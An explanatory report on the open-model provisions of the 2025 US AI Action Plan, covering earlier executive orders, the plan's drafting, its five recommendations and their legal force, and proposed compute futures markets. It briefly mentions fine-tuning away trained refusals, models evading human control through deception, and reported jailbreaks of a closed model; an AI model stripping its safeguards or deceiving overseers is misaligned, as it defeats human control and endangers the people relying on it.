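# The open-source and open-weight AI provisions of the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

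## Open models and federal policy before the Action Plan

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommends steps that federal agencies could take on artificial intelligence (AI) under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A short section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" contains five recommendations about AI models that anyone can download. The Action Plan favours such models. The previous administration was more guarded, and its main order on AI called for a study of downloadable models and for reports to the government from companies that trained very large models of any kind.

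### Weights and degrees of openness

An AI model that writes text or code consists mostly of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. The final values are the model's weights. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (Federal Register, 2023). R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time, according to the news site TestingCatalog. At one byte each, the parameters would fill about 671 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable for a company with a few servers.

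Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, given suitable chips and some standard software. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples to adapt the weights to a particular task, such as sorting insurance claims. A user can keep one version unchanged for years, study the weights to learn how the model works, or train a smaller model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to make six small models, which it published alongside R1.

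The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users send requests over the internet to the developer's service or to a licensed host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a fully open model releases the weights, training data and training code, so outsiders can examine what went into the model and, if they can afford the computing, repeat the training.

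People often call both open-source and open-weight models "open source." DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a "fully open-source model" and released its code and weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. But OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of how open various models are, lists the training data as undocumented, apart from the claim that it came to 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) in Chinese and English. By the stricter definition, R1 is an open-weight model. The difference matters most to researchers. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Allen Institute for AI's comment to the White House on the plan, argued in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that without better fully open models, academics could have plenty of computing power but only unrepresentative models to study.

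Releasing a model's weights involves a trade-off because everyone who downloads them has their own copy. A hospital or bank can use its copy without sending confidential records to an outside company, and no supplier can raise the price, alter the model's behaviour or shut it off. However, the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies for misuse, block a user, fix a flaw overnight or withdraw the model, as the operator of a closed model can. Users can also fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained into it. Biden's order states that public weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation, but also security risks "such as the removal of safeguards within the model".

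### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

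These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The same section required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

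Section 4.6 of the order, on open weights, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report on the risks and benefits of dual-use models with widely available weights, with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, produced the report in 2024. Lambert judged it far more positive about open models than the order had been.

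Neither section banned the release of weights or required developers to ask permission first. The reporting duty applied whether a company planned to sell access to its model or post the weights online, and a developer well below the threshold could publish without telling anyone. Lambert described the order as grouping open models with those "needing pre-release testing" above 10^26 operations, but the text is somewhat narrower. Companies had to report how their models did in tests based on federal guidance and, until that guidance existed, the results of any relevant tests they had already run.

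Even so, the technology industry regarded the Biden administration as unfriendly to open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) recalls that Meta, which published the Llama models, ran publicity campaigns in their defence. Much of the worry seems to have been about later regulation, since section 4.6 of the order also asked for views on "regulatory" ways of managing open weights. The Action Plan, in the copy at AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), complains that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That criticism of how the order treated open weights is easier to defend than the claim that it restricted them.

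### The change of administration and DeepSeek's release

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists 78 Biden-era actions for repeal and makes no argument about AI in particular. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". This order, which does not mention open models, made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave the president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. The same officials had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy.

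DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. The company reported that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's closed model o1, and anyone could download it for free. Investors reacted about a week later. On Monday 27 January, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, including about $600 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). Trump told House Republicans that the release should be a wake-up call for American industry, but also that it was a positive development if someone had found a cheaper way to build AI. Meyer (2025) wrote in the same magazine that the administration appeared to have been as surprised as the markets.

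DeepSeek's influence on the action plan is easy to overstate. Trump ordered the plan four days before the market fell, and the order's language about dominance has no obvious connection to open models. But R1 did change the argument about China. One earlier objection to open release was that it helped Chinese rivals, and Semafor cites reports that Chinese researchers had built military applications on Llama. After R1, American startups were building on a Chinese model, which also disturbed US officials. A good American open model might address that concern, while keeping American weights private would not.

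### Drafting and publication

On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for the Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) listed some twenty possible topics, from chips to export controls, including "open source development". It allowed each respondent up to 15 pages and set a deadline of 15 March. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses, including some from companies and research groups that wanted federal backing for open models.

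The plan names three officials as its authors: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also acting as national security adviser. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined OSTP in mid-April as senior policy adviser for AI, wrote much of it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. After leaving, Ball described the process in interviews with Statecraft (*How to Write the AI Action Plan*) and The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). He was proud of the plan, so the interviews are better evidence of how it was drafted than of how good it was.

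OSTP "held the pen", in Ball's phrase, which meant that it decided between agencies when their comments conflicted. By late April, only weeks after Ball arrived, the draft was already about three-quarters the same as the final text. Ball found some of the public comments extremely useful, especially specific ones on subjects such as power for data centres, but had done most of the research for the plan before entering government. Ball had also already argued for open models in public. Just Security's author page for Ball lists "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race", an article written with Keegan McBride and dated 7 November 2024, more than two months before R1. The plan's support for open models probably owes a good deal to what Ball, its main drafter, already believed.

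Most of the remaining two and a half months went to winning over the agencies. The White House would normally bring every department with a stake in a policy into one process and circulate full drafts, but Ball sent each agency only the parts that concerned it. An agency named in one recommendation received the introductory paragraph and all the recommendations under that heading. Some agencies also received passages that did not name them but in which Ball thought they had an interest. Under this rule, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, both named in the open-models section, would have seen all of that section. White House offices had the complete plan about a month ahead. Other agencies saw the whole plan only at the very end and had to approve only their own parts. Ball also used AI models to simulate objections that agencies might raise.

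Ball did this to work faster, limit leaks and draw fewer objections from officials with no real stake in a passage. But if he had not thought to consult a department that had doubts about open weights, it would have had little chance to raise them before the text was nearly final.

The 180 days ran out on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day. It is 23 pages long, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and contains more than 90 recommendations by Ball's count. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, according to the government's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. One speeds up permits for data centres, one promotes exports of American AI technology, and one, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None of the three is about open models. Unlike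 the plan, the orders bind federal agencies, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted.

Ball announced on 11 August that he had left OSTP. In June 2026 he told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on AI policy and the company's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

### The agencies involved

OSTP coordinates but has little power to do more, and it cannot order an agency to act on the plan. Congress created it and gives it a small budget, and Ball put its staff at 25 or 30 people in the summer of 2025. Under the plan's open-models section, it is responsible for a new federal strategy for AI research and shares the work on a market for compute, the processing capacity that AI needs.

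The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research, mostly at universities. It leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to compute, data and models. NAIRR was still a pilot when the plan came out, and three of the five recommendations involve it.

The other bodies all belong to the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards, and works with OSTP and the NSF on the compute market. NTIA, which had weighed the risks of open weights for Biden, must now encourage smaller businesses to use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, evaluates AI models. It has no role in the open-models section, but elsewhere the plan assigns it to test the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological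 weapons.

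## What the section on open models says and what force it has

The open-models section has eight sentences of explanation, about 160 words, followed by five recommended policy actions. It comes third of the 15 headings under innovation on the summary page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, after deregulation and free speech. *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), published a day after the plan by Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, called the section the strongest federal endorsement of open models so far. The White House (2025) press release for the plan listed exports, data centres, deregulation and free speech as key policies, but not open models.

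### The reasons for supporting open models

The explanation begins with startups, which can use open models "flexibly without being dependent on a closed model provider", in the text at AGORA. To do this, a startup needs only the weights and a licence that allows commercial use, though the section does not mention the licence. Nathan Lambert, in a line-by-line commentary for Interconnects, wrote that training a model from scratch is expensive, while adapting an existing one gives a young company a lot of flexibility at a low running cost. He added that most startups doing this in July 2025 used Qwen, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The argument is sound, but it applies to open models from any country, and at the time the models startups used were mostly Chinese.

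Governments can also worry about depending on one supplier. In 2026, federal officials fell out with a supplier of closed models. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, later told Interconnects that the episode was "probably profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run, though Ball called this a guess.

The plan also says that many businesses and governments hold confidential data that they "cannot send to closed model vendors". Open weights are enough here too. Running the model on one's own machines protects the data, so a hospital that rents an open-weight model from an outside host has given up much of the advantage. "Cannot" is a strong word, since the plan elsewhere recommends that federal agencies give their staff access to frontier language models, and most of the leading American ones are closed. The argument is strongest for records that law or contract keeps inside an organisation.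 Lambert saw such uses building up slowly, for example in health care.

The section calls both open-source and open-weight models "essential" for academic research, which it says often relies on "access to the weights and training data of a model". An open-weight model supplies only the weights, so only fully open models meet this need. Researchers can use the weights to adapt a model or study how it works. But they need to search the training data to find out whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer during training, or whether a bias came from a particular set of documents. They can't do this with DeepSeek's R1, for example, because the company kept the model's training data private.

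The section's last reason is that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", and so have "geostrategic value". It does not mention China or explain how such standards would produce that value. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, came closer to explaining this a week later at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He expected governments to feed tax, health and permit records into AI models to run public services, and thought it would be a huge problem if the underlying model were not American. He was talking about exports of American AI in general, but his remarks fit open models well, since a foreign ministry can download one and adapt it. Weights alone could make a model a standard in business, while published training data would matter more in research.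 Either way, the United States would gain influence over tools and habits rather than control, because a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded.

The section always uses "open-source" and "open-weight" as a pair and defines neither. It comes closest to a definition in its opening description of models that anyone can "download and modify", which fits every open-weight model, including those with secret training data. Executive Order 14179, which commissioned the plan, defines even "AI", by reference to a passage of the US Code (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan can do without definitions because it is a list of recommendations, whereas officials have to know what falls under an order.

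Still, the omission means in practice that NTIA could spend years promoting open-weight models to small businesses, and developers could describe their models as the kind that Washington supports, without anyone publishing any training data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has the most obvious interest in the distinction, but its summary of the plan, *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, raises no objection to the pairing.

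### The developer's choice

The explanation ends by saying that "whether and how" to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The federal government's role is to make open release more attractive by providing a "supportive environment" for open models.

Officials who follow this sentence would not force a company to publish its weights. Nobody in the administration was proposing that, but the plan does recommend compulsion in a related area. Under "Invest in AI-Enabled Science", it recommends that the government require federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets that AI models use in their experiments. It makes no similar recommendation for models, even those that researchers train with public money.

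The section implies that the same officials would not require a developer to get a licence before releasing weights, since an agency has no ground for demanding that developers ask first if the choice is theirs. This is an inference, as the section does not mention licences, testing or permission. It is consistent with what Kratsios said at CSIS, where he objected to the "very weird, arbitrary limits" that he thought Biden's order had set around testing before deployment. The word "how" gives developers further freedom. A company could publish a small model and keep a larger one closed, wait a year before releasing weights, or attach conditions to their use, and still be within the policy.

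The word "fundamentally" leaves some room for government intervention. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed this out in the center's annotated copy of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). NTIA had concluded in 2024 that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions on open weights would ever be appropriate, and Withers thought the plan arguably did not preclude this position. A government could hold that release is normally the developer's decision and still intervene in an extreme case.

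The sentence also covers closed models, and the government has since partly overridden a developer's decision about how to release one. In June 2026 the administration temporarily used export controls to limit non-US persons' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It did so after Anthropic's partners reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers of open models therefore have reason to read the sentence as a statement of attitude rather than a guarantee.

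The sentence does not bind the states either. The plan discourages federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules but also accepts states' right to pass "prudent laws". Whether a state law on releasing weights counts as burdensome or prudent could depend on who is judging.

The promise of a "supportive environment" is even looser. It does not commit the government to paying for an open model, shielding the developer from lawsuits or preferring open models in its own purchases. It also gives a company that earns money from a closed model no new reason to publish the weights. Lambert thought the sentence explained why the leading Western companies released so few open models, since the decision was theirs and they had chosen not to release more. On this reading, the government can do little more than stay out of the way of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so if the country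 wants strong open models, someone has to fund organisations without a competing business to protect. None of the five recommendations is for such funding.

### The five recommended actions

The table gives each action in the plan's own words. "Named lead" means a body the plan puts in charge, not one it only mentions.

| Recommended action | Named lead | Main verb | Intended beneficiaries | Deadline | Money |
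|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the financial market for compute | None; NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot take part, with industry | "Ensure access" | Startups and academics | None | None |
| Widen access to private-sector computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot | None | "Partner" | The research community | None | None |
| Create a lasting operations capability for NAIRR | None | "Build the foundations" | Researchers and educators | None | None |
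| Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan | OSTP | "Continue to foster", by publishing | None named; the plan is to guide federal research spending | None | None |
| Promote open models among smaller businesses | NTIA | "Convene" | Small and medium-sized businesses | None | None |

None of the five recommended actions has a deadline or a budget. The Stanford researchers found no implementation timelines for any task in the plan and no clarity about new funding. The closest the plan comes to a schedule is in its section on evaluating AI, which calls for CAISI to hold meetings "at least twice per year" but sets no date for the first one. Three of the five actions on open models lack a lead agency, compared with about a third of all the plan's recommended actions, as the Stanford team estimated.

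Only the NTIA action mentions open models in its instructions to an agency. A startup could use cheaper compute to train a model without releasing it. Researchers could get access to closed models through NAIRR, and to some extent they already did, since Lambert noted that the programme's resources included API credits, which pay for the use of a model through its developer's service. The strategic plan is meant to guide federal AI research in general.

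The other four actions are plausibly, but only indirectly, connected with open models. Academics and small companies are among those most likely to publish weights, and they need compute to train models worth publishing. But an agency could carry out all four actions without anyone releasing a new open model. The remaining action, NTIA's, is to bring people together to "help drive adoption", which concerns the use of models that already exist.

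### Legal status

The only duty Executive Order 14179 created regarding the plan was to write it and submit it to the president. The order did not instruct agencies to carry out the plan, and its closing provisions state that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The plan is a report, and its introduction, which CNAS reproduces, describes the contents as "policy recommendations". Ball told Statecraft that it contained no "shalls", the word that imposes duties in statutes and orders, and called it a "'should' type document". The law firm Lowenstein likewise advised clients that the plan is "not self-executing", so a recommendation has no effect until an agency acts on it. For example, a startup that still cannot afford compute has no claim against NIST, and a small business cannot make NTIA hold a meeting.

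An agency can do only what its existing powers and money allow, and Ball designed the plan around this limit. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional on the day the plan was published, Ball wrote that the plan listed steps the government could take "with existing funding and statutory authorities" over the next one to three years. (The White House press release gave a more optimistic timeline of "the coming weeks and months".) Without a new law, NTIA can invite companies to a meeting, OSTP can publish a research strategy, and the NSF can sign agreements with companies willing to share their computing resources. Agencies can also issue guidance, ask the public for information and direct any discretionary funds towards a new purpose.

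Larger steps need Congress, which alone can appropriate new money or give a programme a permanent basis in law. The idea for NAIRR goes back to a 2020 bill and has had support from both parties ever since, according to Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, yet five years later it was still a pilot. Lambert wrote in November 2024 that its funding was uncertain and needed congressional action. The plan's request for a "lean and sustainable" operation probably reflects this difficulty. A rule requiring private developers to publish weights, or to ask permission before doing so, would also need a basis in statute, which a recommendation cannot provide. *The AI Action Plan*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, similarly argues that the success of the whole plan depends on Congress as well as the executive branch.

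The president can make a recommendation binding by signing an order, but Trump did not sign one for open models. Ball's comments to Statecraft suggest that this matters. He said the provisions that agencies implement are "the ones where you attach deadlines", or better still the ones that have to be ready when the president is due to speak about them.

Biden's order, which did set deadlines, offers some support for this. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. That was the administration's own count, and it is easier to finish a report on time than to change a market, but the deadlines at least gave outsiders dates on which to check progress.

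The plan has no legal force, but it can still influence what agencies do. Lambert thought that the executive branch had limited power to spend money or make rules, but that its signals mattered to the rest of government and to companies. Ball had hoped for this effect and reported seeing it within weeks. Agencies were citing the plan to justify related work it had not called for, and companies were saying their own projects aligned with it, though Ball suspected some of the companies of flattery. If an agency delays, Ball's remedy is a call to the White House chief of staff, which works only while someone senior in the White House cares about the item.

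### Counting and checking the recommendations

The plan lists 103 bulleted actions, with 58 under innovation, 29 under infrastructure and 16 under diplomacy and security. The Stanford and Wilson Center researchers both use this figure. The law firm Akin Gump counted "over 100 policy directives" in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The lower number, "over 90", comes from the White House press release. Ball repeated it in interviews, and the government technology site GovCIO was still using it in 2026 in *One Year Later*.

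Both figures refer to the same list. "Over 90" is true of 103 but unhelpfully imprecise. The White House did not explain its count, so the reason for the lower figure can only be guessed. It may date from an earlier draft, or someone may have merged overlapping items. At least one recommendation, that CAISI and others build and maintain national security evaluations, appears word for word under both national security and biosecurity. Ball's numbers also seem to have been approximate. Ball told Statecraft that each objective had between two and six actions, but several have one and the objective on permits has seven.

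The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, checked all 103 against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It gave credit only for progress that outsiders could verify, such as published guidance, funding announcements or signed orders.

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
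| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit reasonably concludes that most of the recommendations have made progress, but "partially implemented" is a broad category. For example, officials have brought data-centre projects into a faster federal permitting process, but the audit found no evidence yet that permits were taking less time. Even the seven completed items are administrative outputs, which the audit does not equate with results. Some of the 33 unverifiable items may have been carried out in secret, since the plan gives a lot of work to the military and the intelligence agencies.

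The tally also cannot show how much of the activity the plan caused. The Department of Energy had identified 16 possible sites for data centres on federal land in April 2025, three months before the plan was published. Some of the activity recorded in the audit would presumably have happened without the plan.

According to the Wilson Center, the government's record is strongest on recommendations that a department can satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker where success depends on construction, new appropriations, sustained work across several agencies, or agreement with companies. By that reasoning, the research strategy should have been the easiest of the five open-models actions to finish, and the compute market among the hardest. The audit found that the government had not created the spot or forward market envisioned in the plan.

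## A financial market for computing power

The first and longest of the plan's five recommended actions on open models concerns the market for compute. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers rent them. The biggest providers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out capacity in their very large data centres. According to the plan's text at AGORA, a company that wants compute on this scale must often sign a long-term contract, "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". The plan adds that America has solved this problem for other goods with spot markets, where buyers pay today's price for immediate delivery, and forward markets, where they agree on a price now for later delivery.

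The plan envisages the government working with industry to help "accelerate the maturation" of a financial market for compute. The Wilson Center audit found no such market, but it looked for a federal one, which is a slightly stricter test than the plan's text sets. Private companies run the country's main commodity exchanges under federal supervision. A better test is whether a private market for compute now works and whether any federal body has helped it develop.

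### How the trades would work

The natural unit of computing power is one chip for one hour. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations in parallel. The new financial products mainly track two GPUs, Nvidia's H100 and its faster successor, the B200.

In a spot sale, the owner of an idle chip rents it out immediately at the going rate. Cloud companies already do something similar when they offer chips on demand, but each sets its own price. A spot market would show many sellers' offers side by side, and the price would rise when chips were scarce and fall when they were plentiful.

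A forward contract suits a lab that knows it will need chips in six months. The lab agrees a price today with a particular data centre, which reserves the chips. This makes budgeting easier, but if the data centre goes bankrupt before then, the lab loses both the chips and the agreed price. The data centre faces a similar risk if the lab goes bankrupt.

Futures are standardized forwards traded on an exchange. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment to both. In return, it takes a deposit, called margin, from each and moves money between their accounts every day as the price changes. Anyone who wants to get out early can sell the contract.

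Many futures contracts end without a delivery. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, expects most compute futures to settle in cash at first because computing time is difficult to deliver, according to its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). When a cash-settled contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. The market price usually comes from an index, a kind of average that a data company calculates from many providers' rental prices. A lab can also compare the index with a supplier's quote.

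Resale would make long contracts less risky. A startup that has signed a three-year contract for chips but needs them for only one year could rent them out for the other two, if the contract allowed it. It would find a renter faster if everyone used the same unit and could see the same price.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab needs 1,000 chips for three months. A month has about 730 hours, so the lab needs about 2.19 million chip-hours. The prices in the table are illustrative.

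| Option | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract at $2 an hour | 26.28 million chip-hours × $2 | $52.6 million |
| On-demand rental at $3 an hour | 2.19 million chip-hours × $3 | $6.6 million |
| Three-year contract, with unused hours resold at $1.50 | $52.6 million − (24.09 million chip-hours × $1.50) | $16.4 million |

Resale brings in $36.1 million, but the long contract still costs two and a half times as much as renting on demand. To match the on-demand cost, the lab would have to resell at about $1.91 an hour, nearly the $2 it paid, for 33 months. Every ten cents below that would cost it another $2.4 million. Resale therefore reduces the loss on a long contract but does not justify signing one for a short project.

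At these prices, the lab should rent on demand if it can. But a data-centre owner with 1,000 connected chips may well prefer one tenant for three years to twelve tenants for three months each, with gaps between them, and offer short rentals only in small lots. The plan describes the problem as one of budgets, but a startup with $6.6 million to spend may have more trouble finding a large short-term rental than paying for it.

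Futures protect against a different risk, that the price changes before the lab starts work. *The new currency for the AI economy*, by CME Group, a Chicago company that runs several futures exchanges, describes a contract the company has designed for 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. A lab planning to start in six months could buy 3,000 of these contracts, 1,000 for each month of the project, at $3 per GPU-hour. If the index then rose to $3.60, the lab would pay $7.9 million for its chips and gain $1.3 million on the futures. If the index fell to $2.40, it would pay $5.3 million for the chips and lose $1.3 million on the futures. The net cost would be about $6.6 million in either case.

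However, the futures would not reserve any chips, and they would protect the lab only if its bill moved with the index. If the index rose by 60 cents and the lab's supplier charged 90 cents more, the lab would have to cover an extra $657,000 itself.

The illustrative prices are close to recent H100 prices. Nvidia put the median on-demand price across providers at roughly $2.00 an hour in October 2025 and $2.70 in June 2026. A one-year rental cost about $1.70 an hour in October and $2.35 in March, so in October a customer who committed for a year saved only about 15%. Reported prices for the B200 ranged from about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour. At those rates, the same number of hours would cost between $11.6 million and $15.4 million, though the lab would need fewer hours. Nvidia quotes these figures to persuade investors that its chips hold their value, so it had some reason to choose favorable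 ones.

### Whether a chip-hour can be a commodity

The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be fungible (one unit as good as another), standardised, or liquid enough for people to trade without moving the price. Wheat of a given grade is fungible because a miller buying it does not care which farm it came from.

The differences between chips are probably the easiest of these problems to solve, because an exchange can list separate contracts for an hour on an H100 and an hour on a B200. But each chip has a limited life as a benchmark. CME plans to list contracts up to 36 months ahead, and by then the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, will be about seven years old. Few traders may be willing to commit that far ahead.

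Networking is a bigger obstacle. When a lab trains a model on 1,000 chips, each chip works on part of the job and they exchange results every few seconds, over links much faster than an ordinary internet connection. A thousand chips spread across ten cities are of little use for this, even if they are identical to the chips in a single cluster. The lab is therefore paying partly for the cluster, and an index of hourly prices for single chips may not reflect that. Running a finished model requires much less networking, since a few connected servers are often enough and a user can spread requests over several sites.

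Location and reliability also affect the price. A hospital may have to keep its data in one country, and a company may want chips near its customers so that responses arrive quickly. A cheap rental that the owner can cut off at short notice suits work that can stop and restart, but not a long training run, where losing a few chips can halt all the others until the lab restarts from its last saved copy. The CFTC notes that prices vary "dramatically" across providers, regions and types of contract.

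Compute also cannot be stored. The usual method of pricing futures depends on storage, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If oil for delivery in six months costs much more than oil today, a trader can buy oil now, pay to store it and agree to sell it in six months at a profit. Such trades pull the two prices together. Traders cannot do this with compute, so the price of a compute future is mostly a guess about later supply and demand, and it could be a poor one.

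The lack of storage doesn't necessarily rule out a futures market. Electricity has the same limitation, as the CFTC mentions, and traders have bought and sold electricity futures for decades. But chip-hours, unlike kilowatt-hours, differ depending on their source.

Buyers and sellers have good reason to want futures even though hardware loses value, because they cannot tell which way prices will go. Better chips come out every year or two, so someone who fixes a three-year price may end up paying more than the market rate, like the lab in the example, which pays $2 and resells at $1.50. But from October 2025 to June 2026 the on-demand price of an H100 rose by about a third, although the chip was already old by the industry's standards.

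The small number of large sellers is more worrying because it could undermine the index. By law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC observes that some compute indices rely at least partly on prices the providers post, and asks how to stop a provider from changing its posted price to move the index. It is equally concerned that a provider could shift capacity onto or away from the trading venue an index tracks, or hold back trades while the index company collects prices. A provider that had bought futures on 10 million chip-hours would gain $1 million from each ten-cent rise in the index.

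There are also few public prices to check an index against. The CFTC understands that most of the money in this market is in private deals between two parties, who rarely disclose them. It cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the chips installed by the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

### What the federal bodies could do

The plan does not assign separate tasks to the three federal participants, NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot, but NIST's role is the most obvious. As the government's measurement agency, it could define a standard chip-hour by specifying the chip, its memory, the speed of the links between chips and the share of time the machines must be working. It could also publish tests for checking sellers' claims. The CFTC thinks a compute futures market would probably need such standards, both for the index and for any computing time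 that sellers deliver.

The exchanges may also be able to write the standards themselves, as they once did for crops. According to a Supreme Court ruling quoted by the CFTC, exchanges in the nineteenth century developed standard terms for the quantity and quality of crops and for the time and place of delivery, leaving only the price to settle. CME is doing much the same for compute, with an index from a private company. NIST could add most where exchanges have less to gain, for example by defining what makes a cluster fit for training.

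OSTP could bring the agencies and companies together. NAIRR could report the computing power that researchers need and how long they need it. If NAIRR rented chips itself, it could publish what it paid, so that at least some real prices would be public.

The recommendation does not mention a financial regulator, which is strange because an American exchange has to satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list compute futures. The plan mentions the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere, but only as an agency that might let companies test AI tools under relaxed rules. The CFTC took up the subject anyway and cited the recommendation in its request for comment, much as Ball had seen other agencies do.

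### Indices, exchanges and the CFTC

Silicon Data publishes daily indices of rental prices for the H100, the B200 and other chips, using data from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals. It announced a partnership with CME in May 2026, and CME Group (2026) said in August that futures on the H100 and B200 indices would start trading on 5 October. The formal notice, CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), made the date subject to the CFTC's review.

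Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a large rival of CME, plans futures on an index from a company called Ornn. According to Markets Media, a financial trade publication, Ornn says its index is the first to use only completed transactions. This partly addresses the CFTC's worry about posted prices, though a large provider could still influence the index by choosing when and where to trade. A third company, Architect, announced in May that it had bought an exchange already authorised by the CFTC. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that CME, ICE and Architect were building their contracts on different benchmarks. Competition may produce a better index, but it could also divide a small market into three smaller ones, each with too little trading to give a reliable price.

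The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in a statement that Markets Media reproduced, "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and include futures. Selig called the request a first step towards clear rules. The CFTC is much more cautious in the request itself, where it asks, for example, whether it should allow trading in a contract whose settlement price is based on data it may be unable to see or verify.

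*CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (Baker Botts, 2026) gives the comment deadline as 20 October, fifteen days after CME had hoped to begin trading. The request for comment did not by itself delay the contracts, but *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already complained about the long review. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on elections and other events, was offering a similar product. On 23 October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later", according to *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026).

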